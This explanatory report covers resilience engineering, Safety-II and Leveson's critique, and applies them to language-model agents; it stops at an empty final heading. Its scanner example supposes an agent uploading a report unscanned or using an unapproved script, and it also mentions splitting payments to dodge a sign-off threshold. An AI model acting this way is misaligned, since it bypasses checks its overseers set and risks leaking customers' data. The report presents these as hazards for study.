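# Resilience engineering, Safety-II and adaptive language-model agents

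## What is Safety-II, and what is an adaptive agent?

Resilience engineering is the study of how systems cope with surprise, and of how people build, keep and lose that ability. It took shape in the 2000s and, according to ARPANSA, Australia's radiation and nuclear safety regulator, came out of a conference in Sweden. Two of its leading figures are Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who has worked on nuclear power, aviation and health care, and David Woods, whose theory concerns what happens to a system as it nears its limits. Both hold that nobody can write a procedure for every situation, and that complex systems such as hospitals and air traffic control stay safe largely because something in them adapts when conditions depart from the plan.

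In the cases behind the theory, people usually did the adapting. Software can now do some of it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. It can meet an error halfway through a job and try a different route without anyone telling it to. Hollnagel uses the name Safety-II for the view that this kind of adjustment by people is valuable, and Safety-I for the older view that it is mostly to be distrusted.

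### Two definitions of safety

In their health care white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) define Safety-I as the state in which as few things as possible go wrong, which is what most people mean by safety. Its method is "find and fix". When something goes wrong, investigators look for the part that failed, whether a machine, a procedure or a person, then repair it or put up a barrier. This assumes that a system can be divided into parts that each either work or don't. That describes a pump well enough, but it describes people poorly because what they do varies from day to day, so Safety-I tends to treat them as the weak component. Managers then try to use rules and compliance checks to reduce this variation, or replace people with machines.

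One example of the method is an Australian analysis of blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name, which Hollnagel (2017) cites in *Health Care*, a set of lecture slides. The error happens in roughly one sample in 2,000. The analysts listed causes such as labelling tubes away from the bedside, and made forty recommendations covering environment, staff, equipment, patients, procedure and culture. Hollnagel complains that safety managers count and study the bad cases but rarely the good ones, so they learn almost nothing about how staff get the other 1,999 samples right.

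If safety means few accidents, a perfectly safe organisation has nothing to measure, and its safety managers cannot show that their work does any good. Commercial aviation is close to that point. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, the air traffic white paper that inspired the health-care one, gives the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight as 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in seven million.

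Safety-II means that as many things as possible go right under varying conditions. Hollnagel and colleagues think things go right because people adjust their work to the conditions they find, since procedures leave gaps and time, staff or information runs short. They think the Safety-I explanation, that the parts worked and people followed the procedure, is mostly false. The adjustments are approximate because the same shortages prevent people from making them perfectly. They are usually good enough, but occasionally several combine badly and somebody gets hurt.

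The central claim of Safety-II is that success and failure have the same source, which Hollnagel and colleagues call performance variability. Suppose a hospital required its emergency doctors to read and apply the whole guideline, fifty pages or more, for every patient with a headache. They would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Doctors therefore use the parts that seem to matter for the patient in front of them, and this nearly always works. The same shortcut will one day lead a doctor to skip a paragraph that mattered. A manager who bans the shortcut to prevent that mistake also leaves doctors too little time to keep the department running.

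Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that an investigator should begin by asking how a job usually goes right, since an event that went wrong has probably gone right many times before. Managers should pay attention to events more for their frequency than for their severity. Hollnagel and colleagues also see people as a resource, calling them "the adaptive solution" in the white paper. They base these conclusions on reasoning about the nature of clinical work and do not measure how much the adjustments contribute to safety.

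The same reasoning led to two terms that safety researchers now use widely, work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is what designers, managers and regulators believe happens, or think should happen. Work as done is what people actually do. The gap between the two is bound to be wide, since some publicly funded health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and staff who tried to consult all of them continuously would bring the system to a halt. *Right Flight* (Darby, 2014), a review of Hollnagel's book on the subject, quotes his reasons why managers have trouble seeing the gap: they look from outside and at a distance, and the data reach them late, after being filtered by several layers of the organisation. Hollnagel recommends asking the people who do the work simple questions, such as "What do you do if information is missing?" and "How often do you change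 the way you work?"

Hollnagel and colleagues want managers to combine Safety-II with Safety-I, and they accept that most adverse events are simple enough for Safety-I's find-and-fix approach. Leveson edited the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering* with Hollnagel and Woods, but her *Safety III* (2020), a long reply to Hollnagel, disputes the contrast between the two views.

### The four potentials

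Hollnagel expects a resilient organisation to do more than adjust in the moment. His *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010) lists four things it must be able to do: respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. He called these abilities at the time, but by his 2020 slides, *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials*, he was calling them potentials.

Responding means knowing what to do when something happens and having the means to do it in time, as a fire brigade must. Monitoring means watching for changes that could soon affect the work, as a charge nurse does when counting free beds and absent colleagues before the night shift. Hollnagel insists on indicators that change before trouble occurs, because accident figures are available only afterwards.

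To learn is to behave differently because of experience. ARPANSA suggests checking whether the lessons of an event get into day-to-day procedures. A hospital that files a report on a mislabelled tube but goes on labelling as before has not learned. To anticipate is to look beyond current operations, to new laws, new technology or a change in what customers want. EUROCONTROL's *The Systemic Potentials Management* gives the example of the Covid-19 crisis, when air traffic control organisations had to revise their business models as circumstances changed, and to do so before the need was obvious.

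The right mix of potentials depends on the organisation; a sales company may need to anticipate as much as respond. Hollnagel judges that every organisation puts some effort into responding and very few put serious effort into anticipating. He treats resilience as something an organisation does, so he offers no single score for it. Assessors answer a set of questions about each potential and rate it on a scale from "excellent" to "missing".

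### The agent, the harness and three kinds of adaptation

In Hollnagel's scheme, only people adapt. In the book that Darby reviews, he writes that machines do not need to, because engineers keep their surroundings stable and their operating conditions within narrow limits. According to the white paper, technology can run by itself only while its environment is completely specified, and people have to absorb the variation when it is not. Thermostats and baggage belts fit this description, but agents are harder to classify because developers build them for work that nobody has specified completely.

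Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple loop in *Knowing When to Stop* to study agents that repair software. The agent starts with a written description of a bug and a copy of the code in an isolated environment. At each step, the model receives a history containing the task and every earlier action with its result. It then produces one action, which can be running a command, editing a file, or declaring the job finished. Ordinary software carries out the action, adds the result to the history, and calls the model again. The result may well be an error message, which the model then receives before producing its next action. The loop ends when the agent declares the job finished or has taken eighty steps.

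The harness is the ordinary software in an agent. It supplies the tools, permissions, memory, budgets and checks, and the model can act on the world only through it. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the harness counts the steps and ends the run at a limit. One variant added a tool that lets the agent hand the problem to a person, and another added a monitor that prompts the agent to review the remaining work when a certain pattern of failures appears. Changes like these can alter the agent's behaviour a good deal even when the model stays the same, so how well an agent adapts depends on its harness as well as its model. For example, a model can look for a way round an obstacle if it has a command line, but not if it has only an upload button.

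"Adaptation" covers three different things here, and it helps to keep them apart.

*Within one answer*, a model can write a wrong step and correct it a few lines later without running a tool. Because the correction uses only information the model already had, the model can fix an arithmetic error this way but cannot discover that a server is down.

*Within one run*, an agent adapts when an action returns an unexpected result and that result, now part of its history, changes what it does next. Most of what people mean by recovery happens this way, as the agent retries, switches tools, replans or asks for help. The model's parameters, the numbers that training fixed, do not change during the run, so the adaptation disappears with the history unless something saves it.

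*Between runs*, an adaptation can be saved. A note may go into a memory file that later runs read, a developer may add a rule to the harness, or the company may train the model further. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that works both within a run and between runs. It checks the agent's situation for signs of an incident, guides the agent through containing the damage and recovering with its own tools, and then generates a rule that blocks similar incidents in future runs. Xiao, Sun and Chen built it because, in their view, existing safety mechanisms for agents concentrate almost exclusively on preventing failures in advance, which is Safety-I in Hollnagel's terms. The system's last step is also Safety-I to a degree, because deriving a rule from one bad event is find and fix, even when a language model does it.

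The distinction matters for the four potentials. If an agent works around a broken tool on Monday and meets the same broken tool on Tuesday with an empty history, it has responded twice without learning. Whether the whole system learns depends on the harness and the people who read the logs.

### A report to upload and a scanner that is down

Suppose a company asks an agent to scan a report for sensitive data such as customers' names, check that the company has authorised the report's release to a business partner, and upload it to the partner's site. The instructions list the steps in that order, and they are the company's work as imagined. Today the scanner is down. The agent calls it and gets an error message, which the instructions don't cover.

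The agent could *retry*. If the fault is temporary, that is enough, and retrying is also the easiest way to find out whether it is. Chen and colleagues separate faults that clear on a retry from persistent barriers, which only outside help can remove, and the first error message often doesn't show which kind the agent has met.

It could *use another scanner*. This might be a second service that the company has approved for the purpose, or a script that the agent writes on the spot to search the text for card numbers and e-mail addresses. Either would let the agent log that it had scanned the report, but nobody has approved the script or knows what it misses.

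The agent could *upload the report unscanned*. The upload tool will work unless the harness makes the upload depend on a completed scan. The company may even have authorised the release, but that authorisation covers only who may receive the report, not what it contains.

Or it could *stop and report* by telling a person that the scanner is down, what it has tried, and what has to happen before the work can go on. This is called escalation, and it means that the report is late and somebody has to deal with the message.

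People who manage safety by the two views would notice different things.

| What the agent does | What a Safety-I manager would notice | What a Safety-II manager would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, and the scan works | Nothing, since no harm followed | An everyday adjustment; how often does the work depend on it? |
| Uses another scanner | Nothing, unless data leak or an audit turns up an unapproved tool | A substitute that keeps the work going; is it good enough? |
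| Uploads unscanned | A broken rule if someone checks, an incident if data leak | An apparent success, until someone looks at how the agent did the work |
| Stops and reports | No harm, so a safe outcome | An upload that did not happen; was stopping an acceptable result? |

The last two rows need some care, because Hollnagel and colleagues allow for stopping even though it looks like a plain failure if the aim is for as many things as possible to go right. They point out that people in well-engineered industries can often put work off when conditions turn bad, as when an airline cancels a flight because of the weather, but that much of health care has no such option because the patient cannot wait. The report can probably wait, so a company could reasonably count a prompt, clear message about the scanner as the job going right.

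The unscanned upload is a difficult case for both views. Suppose, for illustration, that one report in fifty contains something sensitive. An agent that skips the scan will then deliver forty-nine out of fifty reports without harming anyone. A manager who counts accidents sees no problem until a sensitive report goes out, and a manager who counts successful deliveries sees a very good agent. Someone who took Safety-II seriously would look beyond both counts. The white paper warns that many adverse outcomes come from shortcuts that accumulate under poor supervision, and it advises studying the work as well as the result. Here that means reading the agent's log on an ordinary day, when the upload went through and nobody complained.

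In the retry, the second scanner and the unscanned upload, the agent looks for another route when the first is blocked. Hollnagel regards this disposition in people such as nurses and air traffic controllers as the main reason why systems work. It is less clear whether the same disposition in an agent makes the whole system of model, harness and people safer. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies, among other dilemmas of deployment, that persistence may let an agent recover by itself or only prolong the failure, and that escalation may hand a problem over smoothly or dump it on somebody else.

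## What happens when an adaptive system nears its limits?

Hollnagel mostly explains why people's adjustments work, while Woods starts from what happens when people run out of room to adjust. According to an interview in Increment, *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), he helped found resilience engineering in response to several NASA accidents, including the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for which he was an advising investigator. He built his theory largely from studies of people at work, but it covers any unit that adapts, from one person to a network of organisations, so one can try its definitions on an agent.

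### Four meanings of resilience

In *Four concepts for resilience*, Woods (2015) distinguished four ways engineers use the word "resilience". *Rebound* means returning to normal after a shock. *Robustness* means withstanding a wider range of shocks. *Graceful extensibility* means extending the system's capacity when a surprise challenges its limits. *Sustained adaptability* means being able to keep adapting over the long run as conditions change.

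*Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, the Energy Academic Group's paper on military infrastructure, takes examples from electricity supply. Crews that quickly repair failed equipment provide rebound, and microgrids (small local grids) provide adaptability. Composite power poles are more robust than wooden ones, but they cost more and make rebound harder, so increasing one kind of resilience can reduce another.

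Woods thinks that defining resilience as rebound or robustness leaves out too much. Rebound focuses on the period after a shock, but recovery depends on capacity the system had beforehand, such as a utility's repair crews. Designers can make a system robust only against disturbances they have thought of, and doing so may make it worse at handling others. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) cites a paper by Carlson and Doyle for the point that systems tuned to withstand foreseen stresses can still be fragile when something unexpected happens or the design contains a mistake. Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb*, a summary of Woods's ideas, describes resilience as what a system can still draw on when it meets a disturbance nobody designed for.

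Woods uses "surprise" to mean an event that does not fit the assumptions about the world on which people based the system. Such events can be quite common, and a rare event is not necessarily a surprise. For example, a flood that comes once a century is no surprise to a town that built its walls for one.

In the broken scanner example, a harness that retries three times is robust against a brief network fault. The company rebounds if it repairs the scanner and clears the backlog by evening. If the supplier has withdrawn the scanner for good, neither retrying nor repair will help. The company then shows graceful extensibility if its security staff can check urgent reports by hand that week. It shows sustained adaptability if it can keep making such adjustments as its tools, partners and privacy rules change.

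### Saturation and the stress–strain picture

Every system can handle a certain range of demands by working as it normally does. Woods calls the edge of this range the boundary. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes it as a zone that may be sharp or blurred and can move, and warns that the people responsible for a system easily become overconfident about where it lies. When events push a brittle system past its boundary, its performance collapses. A system with graceful extensibility carries on by changing how it works, using new resources, responses, relationships and priorities. Emergency departments do this when a disaster brings in many casualties at once.

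Capacity for manoeuvre is the room a unit has left to respond, and saturation is the state in which it has none. Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing a unit's remaining capacity with what current and coming events will require. An emergency department with four free beds is at low risk on a quiet Tuesday and at high risk ten minutes after a bus crash. Woods then uses this risk to define brittleness a second way, as having too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation.

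Woods and his colleague John Wreathall use an analogy from materials engineering to explain how a system approaches its limit. An engineer tests a metal bar by increasing the load on it, called the stress, and measuring how far it stretches, called the strain. At first the bar stretches in proportion to the load. Beyond a certain point it stretches much more for each increase in load, and eventually it breaks. A brittle material breaks after little or no stretching.

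In their version, the demands on an organisation replace the load, and the way it stretches to meet them replaces the strain. In the first part of the curve, existing plans, staff and procedures cover the growing demand. For example, an emergency department with more patients than usual calls in its on-call nurses. In the second part, the planned resources are no longer enough and gaps open in the work. People fill the gaps with extra effort and improvisation, for example by treating patients in a corridor. If the gaps grow faster than people can fill them, the organisation fails. It may also reorganise, for example by taking over another ward and changing which patients it treats first, which gives it a new range in which it can handle rising demand.

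Somebody looking from a distance may not be able to tell the second part of the curve from the first, since patients are still getting treated in both. Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge realise, because staff anticipate bottlenecks and quietly compensate. Managers under pressure to produce more may then cut the spare time or staff that made the compensation possible.

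### Two assumptions and ten proto-theorems

Woods's 2018 theory of graceful extensibility assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), a blog post for software engineers, concedes that both assumptions sound banal but adds that people who design systems often fail to take them into account. Woods uses the assumptions to derive ten statements that he calls proto-theorems, which are argued in words rather than equations and fall into three groups.

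The first group is about managing the risk of saturation.

1. Every unit can adapt only so far, and nobody knows exactly where its limit lies.
2. Events beyond that limit will keep occurring, and a unit that cannot respond to them is brittle.
3. Every unit therefore risks saturation and needs some way to extend its capacity when demands threaten to use it up.

The second is about networks of adaptive units.

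4. No unit of any size can manage the risk of saturation alone, so units have to coordinate.
5. Neighbouring units can monitor and influence one another, and what they do either extends or constricts the capacity of the unit in trouble.
6. Units that pursue their own goals change the pressures on the units around them, each of which then looks for a better compromise among its own goals.

The third, which Woods calls outmanoeuvring constraints, is about limits that come from a unit's position and knowledge.

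7. A unit performs differently near saturation than far from it, so it needs both a base capacity for normal demands and an extended capacity for surprises, and the two compete for resources.
8. Every unit is in some particular place in the network, and no place is best or gives a view of everything.
9. Any point of view reveals some things and hides others, and people get round this by changing and comparing points of view.
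10. No unit has a fully accurate picture of its own capacity or anyone else's, so misjudgement is normal and reducing it takes continual effort.

The claim that no unit can manage alone follows from the statements before it. A hospital ward might keep spare beds and staff for emergencies, but those reserves are finite too, so an event will eventually exceed them and the ward will need capacity from outside. Merging the ward into a larger department only moves the limit, because the department's capacity is also finite. The argument is about the long run, so a ward may still cope by itself for years.

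Neighbouring units do not always help one that is near its limits. Stephens, Woods and Patterson studied "boarding", in which admitted patients wait in the emergency department for a bed elsewhere. Units adapted to lower their own risk of saturation, which sometimes reduced the capacity of other parts of the hospital. A ward that is slow to accept patients protects its own staff but leaves the emergency department with fewer beds for the next ambulance. To help, a unit must first notice that another is struggling, and Woods suggests watching for signs that a unit is working harder and harder to stay in control.

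The theory matters in practice largely because base and extended capacity compete. Far from saturation, an organisation improves by getting the same performance from fewer resources, for example by running a ward with one nurse fewer. Near saturation, it improves by getting more performance from the resources it has. Savings made far from saturation often remove the resources people would have used near it. Woods does not conclude that organisations should stop being efficient, because a unit needs both capacities and extended capacity also costs money.

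He also thinks that units tend to underestimate demands and overestimate their base capacity. They find out where the boundary is only by running into surprises near it. Some companies that run critical digital services therefore accept small failures, even during important periods of operation, and review each one for lessons without assigning blame. The next failure will probably be different, but the staff will have practised recognising an anomaly, coordinating and stopping it from spreading.

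### Three ways to fail

If adaptation keeps systems going, it also matters how adaptation fails. In a 2011 chapter that draws on urban firefighting and crisis management, Woods and Branlat describe three basic patterns of failure.

*Decompensation* happens when troubles grow and spread faster than the system can respond, until it has used up its capacity. At first, automatic or routine responses often compensate for the growing disturbance and hide it from the people who might step in. When these responses reach their limit, the collapse looks sudden. Fire commanders guard against this by keeping some crews in reserve and by asking for more before they are sure they need them, because waiting until they are sure would be too late.

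Groups are *working at cross-purposes* when each does what makes sense for its own task but together they make things worse. Two fire crews attacking a fire from opposite sides can endanger each other. Hospital boarding is a slower example. Everyone involved may already be working hard and competently, so telling them to try harder does not help.

*Getting stuck in outdated behaviours* means relying on methods that worked in the past after the world has changed. Woods regards the Columbia accident as a vivid case because the organisation, while under pressure to keep up production, discounted evidence that it was operating well outside its boundaries.

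Woods names a skill that reduces the risk of each pattern: anticipation for decompensation, synchronising across roles and levels for working at cross-purposes, and learning before a collapse for outdated behaviour. All three involve noticing a problem while there is still capacity to respond.

### An agent near its limits

The definitions of saturation and capacity for manoeuvre come from Woods. The claims about agents that follow are this report's inferences from those definitions and from how harnesses work. Woods has since addressed the design of software agents in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025).

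Steps are the easiest part of an agent's capacity to count. Chen and colleagues stopped their software-repair agents after eighty. Suppose an agent has used fifty-five and the remaining work normally takes fifteen. It has twenty-five left, so its margin is ten, and a single error that takes twelve steps to track down would exceed it. The risk of saturation is therefore already considerable when almost a third of the budget remains.

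*Context* is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. Every error message and every file the agent opens takes up some of it. When it is full, the harness has to either end the run or drop or summarise part of the history, which may remove the instruction to scan the report before uploading it. The agent may then work badly even if it has plenty of steps left.

*Permissions* behave differently, because using them does not consume them. They determine how many ways an agent can do a task. An agent that may call two approved scanners has more room to adapt than an agent that may call one. Extra permissions also give an agent more ways to do damage, so more capacity is not always better.

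*Reversible actions* preserve options. An agent that edits a separate copy of the code can discard its changes and start again, but an agent that has sent the report to the business partner cannot get it back. Sending it may therefore reduce the agent's capacity more than fifty failed scans would.

The last component is *access to help*, which may be a tool for escalation, a person who reads the messages or another service that can take over. It matters most because, in Woods's theory, every unit eventually needs capacity from others. An escalation tool doesn't add to this access if nobody reads its messages.

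Saturation is obvious when a run reaches the step limit with the work half done, but it can also occur much earlier. If the scanner's supplier has revoked the company's account and the agent has no other approved scanner, nothing the agent is allowed to do will produce a scan. Its capacity for manoeuvre on that part of the task is zero, and it can only ask for help. It may still have seventy steps left, so someone who monitors only the step counter will think it has plenty of room.

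Strain may be harder to notice in an agent than in a person. A nurse with too many patients hurries, skips breaks and sounds tired, and colleagues can react. An agent's progress notes can sound as calm at step 79 as at step 5. Repeated errors, a shrinking budget and a string of similar commands are probably better signals, but someone has to build a harness that records them and alerts people.

An agent's neighbours include the person who gave it the task, the people who run the tools it depends on, other agents, and the security staff who would deal with a leak. The harness can be treated as a neighbour, because it can grant more steps or cut off a tool, or as a single unit with the model, because it supplies most of the agent's capacity. Agents can reduce each other's capacity without any contact between them. If twenty agents keep retrying the same overloaded scanner, together they may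 keep it down, even though each retry is reasonable on its own.

That is working at cross-purposes, and the other two failure patterns also occur in agents. An agent decompensates when each fix breaks something else and it spends its remaining steps repairing the damage. It gets stuck in outdated behaviour when it repeats a command that worked an hour ago but no longer does, or follows a note in its memory file about a workaround that the company has since forbidden. The fire commanders' rule about asking early also applies to agents, because an agent that escalates at step 79 of 80 has one step left to explain what it tried and what state it has left things in.

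Woods describes a unit as responsible for its goals in the sense that it experiences the consequences of meeting or missing them, as a hospital ward does when it runs out of beds. This fits an agent badly, because its involvement ends with the run, and the consequences fall on the person waiting for the report, the company and its customers. On a strict reading, the adaptive unit would be the agent together with the people who answer for its work. That reading makes it harder to count a run as successful when the agent has only passed its problem to someone else.

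### How far can anyone test the theory?

Moerman and colleagues made what they call a first attempt at an empirical test. They studied the V250, a high-speed train that the Dutch and Belgian railways introduced between Amsterdam and Brussels under the name Fyra. The project took more than eleven years, and the supplier delivered five years late. The service began on 9 December 2012. On 17 January 2013 the operators withdrew every train, after one had lost a base plate because of ice and others had repeated incidents. They had cancelled the old rail service and had no fallback ready.

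The researchers collected 430 items from reports, videos and internal memos and selected 176 that were relevant to the theory. They divided the ten proto-theorems into 24 smaller statements and judged that the history of the train matched 21 of them. For example, the contractor mainly wanted to produce and deliver trains, while the operators wanted its help with faults, which fits the claims about local goals. Optimism in every phase of the project fits the claim that misjudgement is normal.

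This is weak support, for reasons the researchers partly acknowledge. They studied one case, one person did all the coding, and they did not compare the evidence with a rival theory. They chose the V250 because it had failed, and without a successful project for comparison, it is hard to know whether successful projects show the same patterns. Their standard for a match was also loose. They counted the claim that units near saturation need to extend their capacity as confirmed, although the evidence was that fixed plans had limited such extensions. A project that had extended its capacity would presumably have confirmed the claim too.

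The three statements that did not match are more informative, because they contain the ideas that distinguish Woods's theory from the ordinary observation that big projects are hard and partners argue. The researchers did not find capacity for manoeuvre as a recognisable quantity, and they note that nobody can yet measure it. They also found no one treating risk as a function of how much capacity remained, and no evidence for the distinction between base and extended capacity.

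The lack of a measure of capacity for manoeuvre is the main problem, because without one the theory can become circular. A system's collapse can be explained by saying it had too little capacity, and its survival by saying it had enough. To avoid this, researchers have to measure capacity before they know the outcome. Control engineers can do so in narrow cases. For example, an aircraft's control surface can move only so far, so its distance from that limit is a sensible measure of the remaining capacity. Woods cites work on a flight-control algorithm as a step in this direction, but a railway project or a hospital has no such physical limit.

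The proto-theorems also differ in how easily they could be refuted. Three of them nearly restate the assumptions: capacity is finite, surprises will come, and every unit has a limited point of view. It is hard to imagine an observation that would refute these, and they are useful mainly as reminders. Two others could turn out to be false. One is that, for a given amount of resources, improving normal performance reduces the capacity to handle surprises, and the other is that units tend to overestimate themselves.

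Agents may be a better place to test these two ideas than railways, because a researcher can run the same task hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. A researcher could take two versions of an agent with the same model and budget, tune one to finish ordinary tasks in as few steps as possible, and then break a tool halfway through a task in a way that neither version has met. If Woods is right, the tuned version should do better on ordinary tasks and worse when the tool breaks. If it does better at both, that would be evidence against his view, at least for agents. A researcher could also ask an agent at each step whether it will finish within its limit, and compare the answers with what happens. Steps and context are easy to count in these experiments, but access to help is not, because in real use it depends on whether someone is available.

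## Can safety be judged from what goes right?

Hollnagel and colleagues advise managers to study ordinary work, and they also claim that under Safety-II the more acceptable outcomes a system produces, "the higher the level of safety is". This would help very safe organisations, which have plenty of successes to count but hardly any accidents. Hollnagel and colleagues add that it resolves the possible conflict between safety and productivity. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, argues in a paper on health care that the claim is false.

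### Leveson's objections

Leveson complains that Hollnagel never defines "go right". A hospital has many goals, and it can meet most of them without becoming any safer. It may serve meals that patients enjoy, or increase its profit by employing fewer people, which probably endangers patients. She also imagines a chemical plant that meets its daily quota while toxic chemicals escape. Output and pollution could rise together, so a manager who only tracked quotas would not learn about the leak.

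Leveson points out that if "going right" just means that no accident happens, then Hollnagel's statement that it is more important that things go right than that things do not go wrong means that having no accident is more important than having no accident. The white paper's definition falls between these extremes, because it counts outcomes that are "intended and acceptable". The word "acceptable" can exclude a quota that the plant met while poisoning a river, but only if somebody has already decided which losses are unacceptable and checks for them, which is what Leveson wants done first.

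She also objects to treating reliability as safety, because safety, unlike reliability, depends on context. Most modern guns fire reliably, but firing one is safe in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, and unsafe in a crowded shopping mall. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a similar gap in multi-agent workflows, where the whole workflow can break a policy even though every step passes its own check and no component fails. For example, an agent might approve five payments that are each below the amount that requires a manager's signature but together exceed it.

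Leveson objects to learning from success because it makes people overconfident. After a long period without losses, people tend to believe that the risk has fallen, when only their perception of it has changed, and they may then take more chances. Clinicians used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in the operator's habits combined to give a patient a massive overdose. Similarly, someone who skips a step and sees no harm concludes that the step was unnecessary. Leveson follows the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in thinking that people seeking efficiency drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour and usually find out where it is only by crossing it.

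One of Leveson's cases is stronger evidence against Hollnagel's measure than against his theory. A nurse had never given a certain drug before surgery, and no patient had suffered from the omission. The hospital then introduced a new operation for which patients needed the drug. Nobody told the nurse that giving it was now her job, the doctor was confused about this too, and their usual handover did not cover it. The hospital investigated after the third time this happened. A count of successes would have included all the earlier operations and given no warning. But the nurse was doing what she had always done, and only the surroundings had changed. Leveson says she cannot work out what Hollnagel means by his claim that things happen in the same way whatever the outcome, but her own case looks like a good example of it.

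Leveson also argues that Safety-I describes no real practice, because purely reactive safety has never been the norm in any industry. She notes that hospitals sterilise instruments without waiting for an outbreak. This objection is weaker, and much of the disagreement here is about terminology. The white paper's Safety-I already includes finding hazards in advance to eliminate or contain them. The paper also lists Leveson's own accident model among those that assume every accident has findable causes. She in turn accepts that standard safety engineering explains accidents as linear chains of events starting from a root cause, which is one of Hollnagel's criticisms of Safety-I.

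### Safety as the control of hazards

Leveson calls her alternative Safety-III and defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable. A hazard is a system state that can lead to such a loss, and safety work means eliminating or controlling hazards. Analysts begin with the losses and hazards, then work out how each hazard could arise, including under the worst conditions.

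Designers then look for the best available remedy. For example, hospitals deliver medicine, oxygen and nutrition through tubes, and connecting the wrong ones can kill a patient. The best solution is to make the wrong tubes impossible to connect. If that is impossible or too expensive, rules and training can make a wrong connection less likely. The last resort is a way to notice a wrong connection and reverse it before it does serious harm. Leveson would usually provide both prevention and a way to detect and reverse errors.

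All this resembles ordinary safety engineering. Safety-III differs mainly in its theory of accidents. Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control over the whole system, including its managers and the communication between its parts, and she rejects the idea of a root cause. In the nurse's case, she would change the handover, the assignment of duties and how the hospital introduces new operations.

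Safety-III gives people considerable freedom to adjust their work. Leveson thinks that people usually vary their work for good reasons, and that variation is a safety problem only when it goes outside safe boundaries. Designers should arrange the system so that nobody gets hurt even then. In the scanner example, the hazard would be an unscanned report leaving the company, and the agent would be free to retry, wait or use another approved scanner.

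But Leveson sometimes wants a firm constraint, and so disagrees with the white paper, which rejects managing safety by imposing constraints on normal work. For example, pilots must lock the cockpit door. This rule can do harm, as in the Germanwings crash, when the copilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain. Leveson still defends it because intruders are a more likely danger, and crews now have override codes.

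She also argues that the ability to adapt depends on design. People can deal with a hazard only if they can detect it, get accurate information in time, and have a way to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The highly trained operators tried to respond, but they had lost both their information systems and the power they needed to act.

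Leveson's evidence for Safety-III is not much better than Hollnagel's for Safety-II. She credits safety engineering with aviation's low accident rates, but aviation changed in many other ways over the same decades, and she doesn't compare it with an industry that took a different approach under similar conditions. For health care, she claims only that the first uses of Safety-III are very promising.

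### What has Safety-II achieved in practice?

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, reviewed Safety-II and two related movements that also encourage managers to look at the presence of good things. He found no published, peer-reviewed evidence that any of their ideas work in practice. He also found that their only method of their own was Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps the functions in a job and how variation in one affects the others.

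Cooper's main numerical point is that a high success rate can conceal a lot of harm. About 125 million people worked in the United States in 2019, and 5,333 of them, or about one in 23,000, died from injuries at work. If only 99.9% had escaped unharmed, there could have been 125,000 deaths. Cooper credits the lower actual toll to the traditional focus on what goes wrong. The figures support the point about success rates, but they don't show that this focus caused the lower toll.

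Cooper also has some evidence on positive measures. The Australian construction industry has used them since 1994 to track what companies do to manage safety, and researchers have rarely found reliable links between these measures and injuries. His example of deep-sea fishing is less fair. Captains there decide alone and go on fishing in increasingly dangerous weather, and fatal incidents halve when the industry has formal safety structures. Cooper calls the captains' behaviour pure resilience engineering, but Woods would probably say they are ignoring their system's boundary. Cooper has a company, BSMS, and recommends behaviour-management methods on which he has published, so he has a stake in the argument.

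Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, are more sympathetic, and the difficulties they report are practical. FRAM helps staff describe how they really work but gives little guidance on what to change afterwards. Hollnagel's book on the method suggests "dampening" variation that is getting out of control, but Verhagen and colleagues point out that he does not explain how to do this without constraining people, which is what he criticises in Safety-I. There is also an almost limitless amount of everyday work to study, and hospitals already struggle to investigate their adverse events. Judging Safety-II by counting adverse events seems paradoxical, but nobody has agreed on another measure. Verhagen and colleagues suggest assessing abilities such as learning the way teachers assess competence, for example with portfolios.

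Verhagen and colleagues also reinterpret some successful projects. The Michigan Keystone project used a checklist, a supply cart and a change of culture to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters, and local teams had to adapt the checklist to their own wards. Verhagen and colleagues see this adaptation as Safety-II at work. They may be right, but one can describe almost any successful project this way afterwards, so the example does not test the theory.

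### What the two sides concede

Defenders of Safety-II can reply that they never wanted managers to ignore failure. The white paper recommends that managers combine the two views and "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure". Verhagen and colleagues suggest using each view for different kinds of work. Strict routines and checklists suit specialised clinics that do the same operation many times. Teams treating patients with several illnesses at once need more freedom, and extra barriers may make these teams' work more complicated and less safe.

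Ordinary work shows how people cope before anything fails. Verhagen and colleagues describe an experienced hospital secretary who kept a personal checklist of patients' blood-thinning medication before surgery, although this was not formally her job. When a plan looked unusual, she phoned the doctors to check that it was intended. Her checklist would probably never appear in an accident report, because it helped to prevent accidents. A hospital that did not know about the checklist could lose that protection when she retired.

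Leveson concedes more than her tone suggests. She says people can learn from things that go right, though she thinks this learning is weak compared with learning from failure or careful experiments. She expects operators to depart from unsafe procedures. Her own method requires people to check, during normal operation, that the designers' assumptions still hold, which is hard to do without looking at ordinary work. Cooper agrees that workers are a source of solutions, and he can imagine tight rules in the part of a gas plant that handles poisonous gas and looser ones in its offices.

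So both sides could accept studying ordinary work as one source of evidence about hazards, but none of these replies establishes that more successes mean more safety.

### What 1,000 harmless runs can prove

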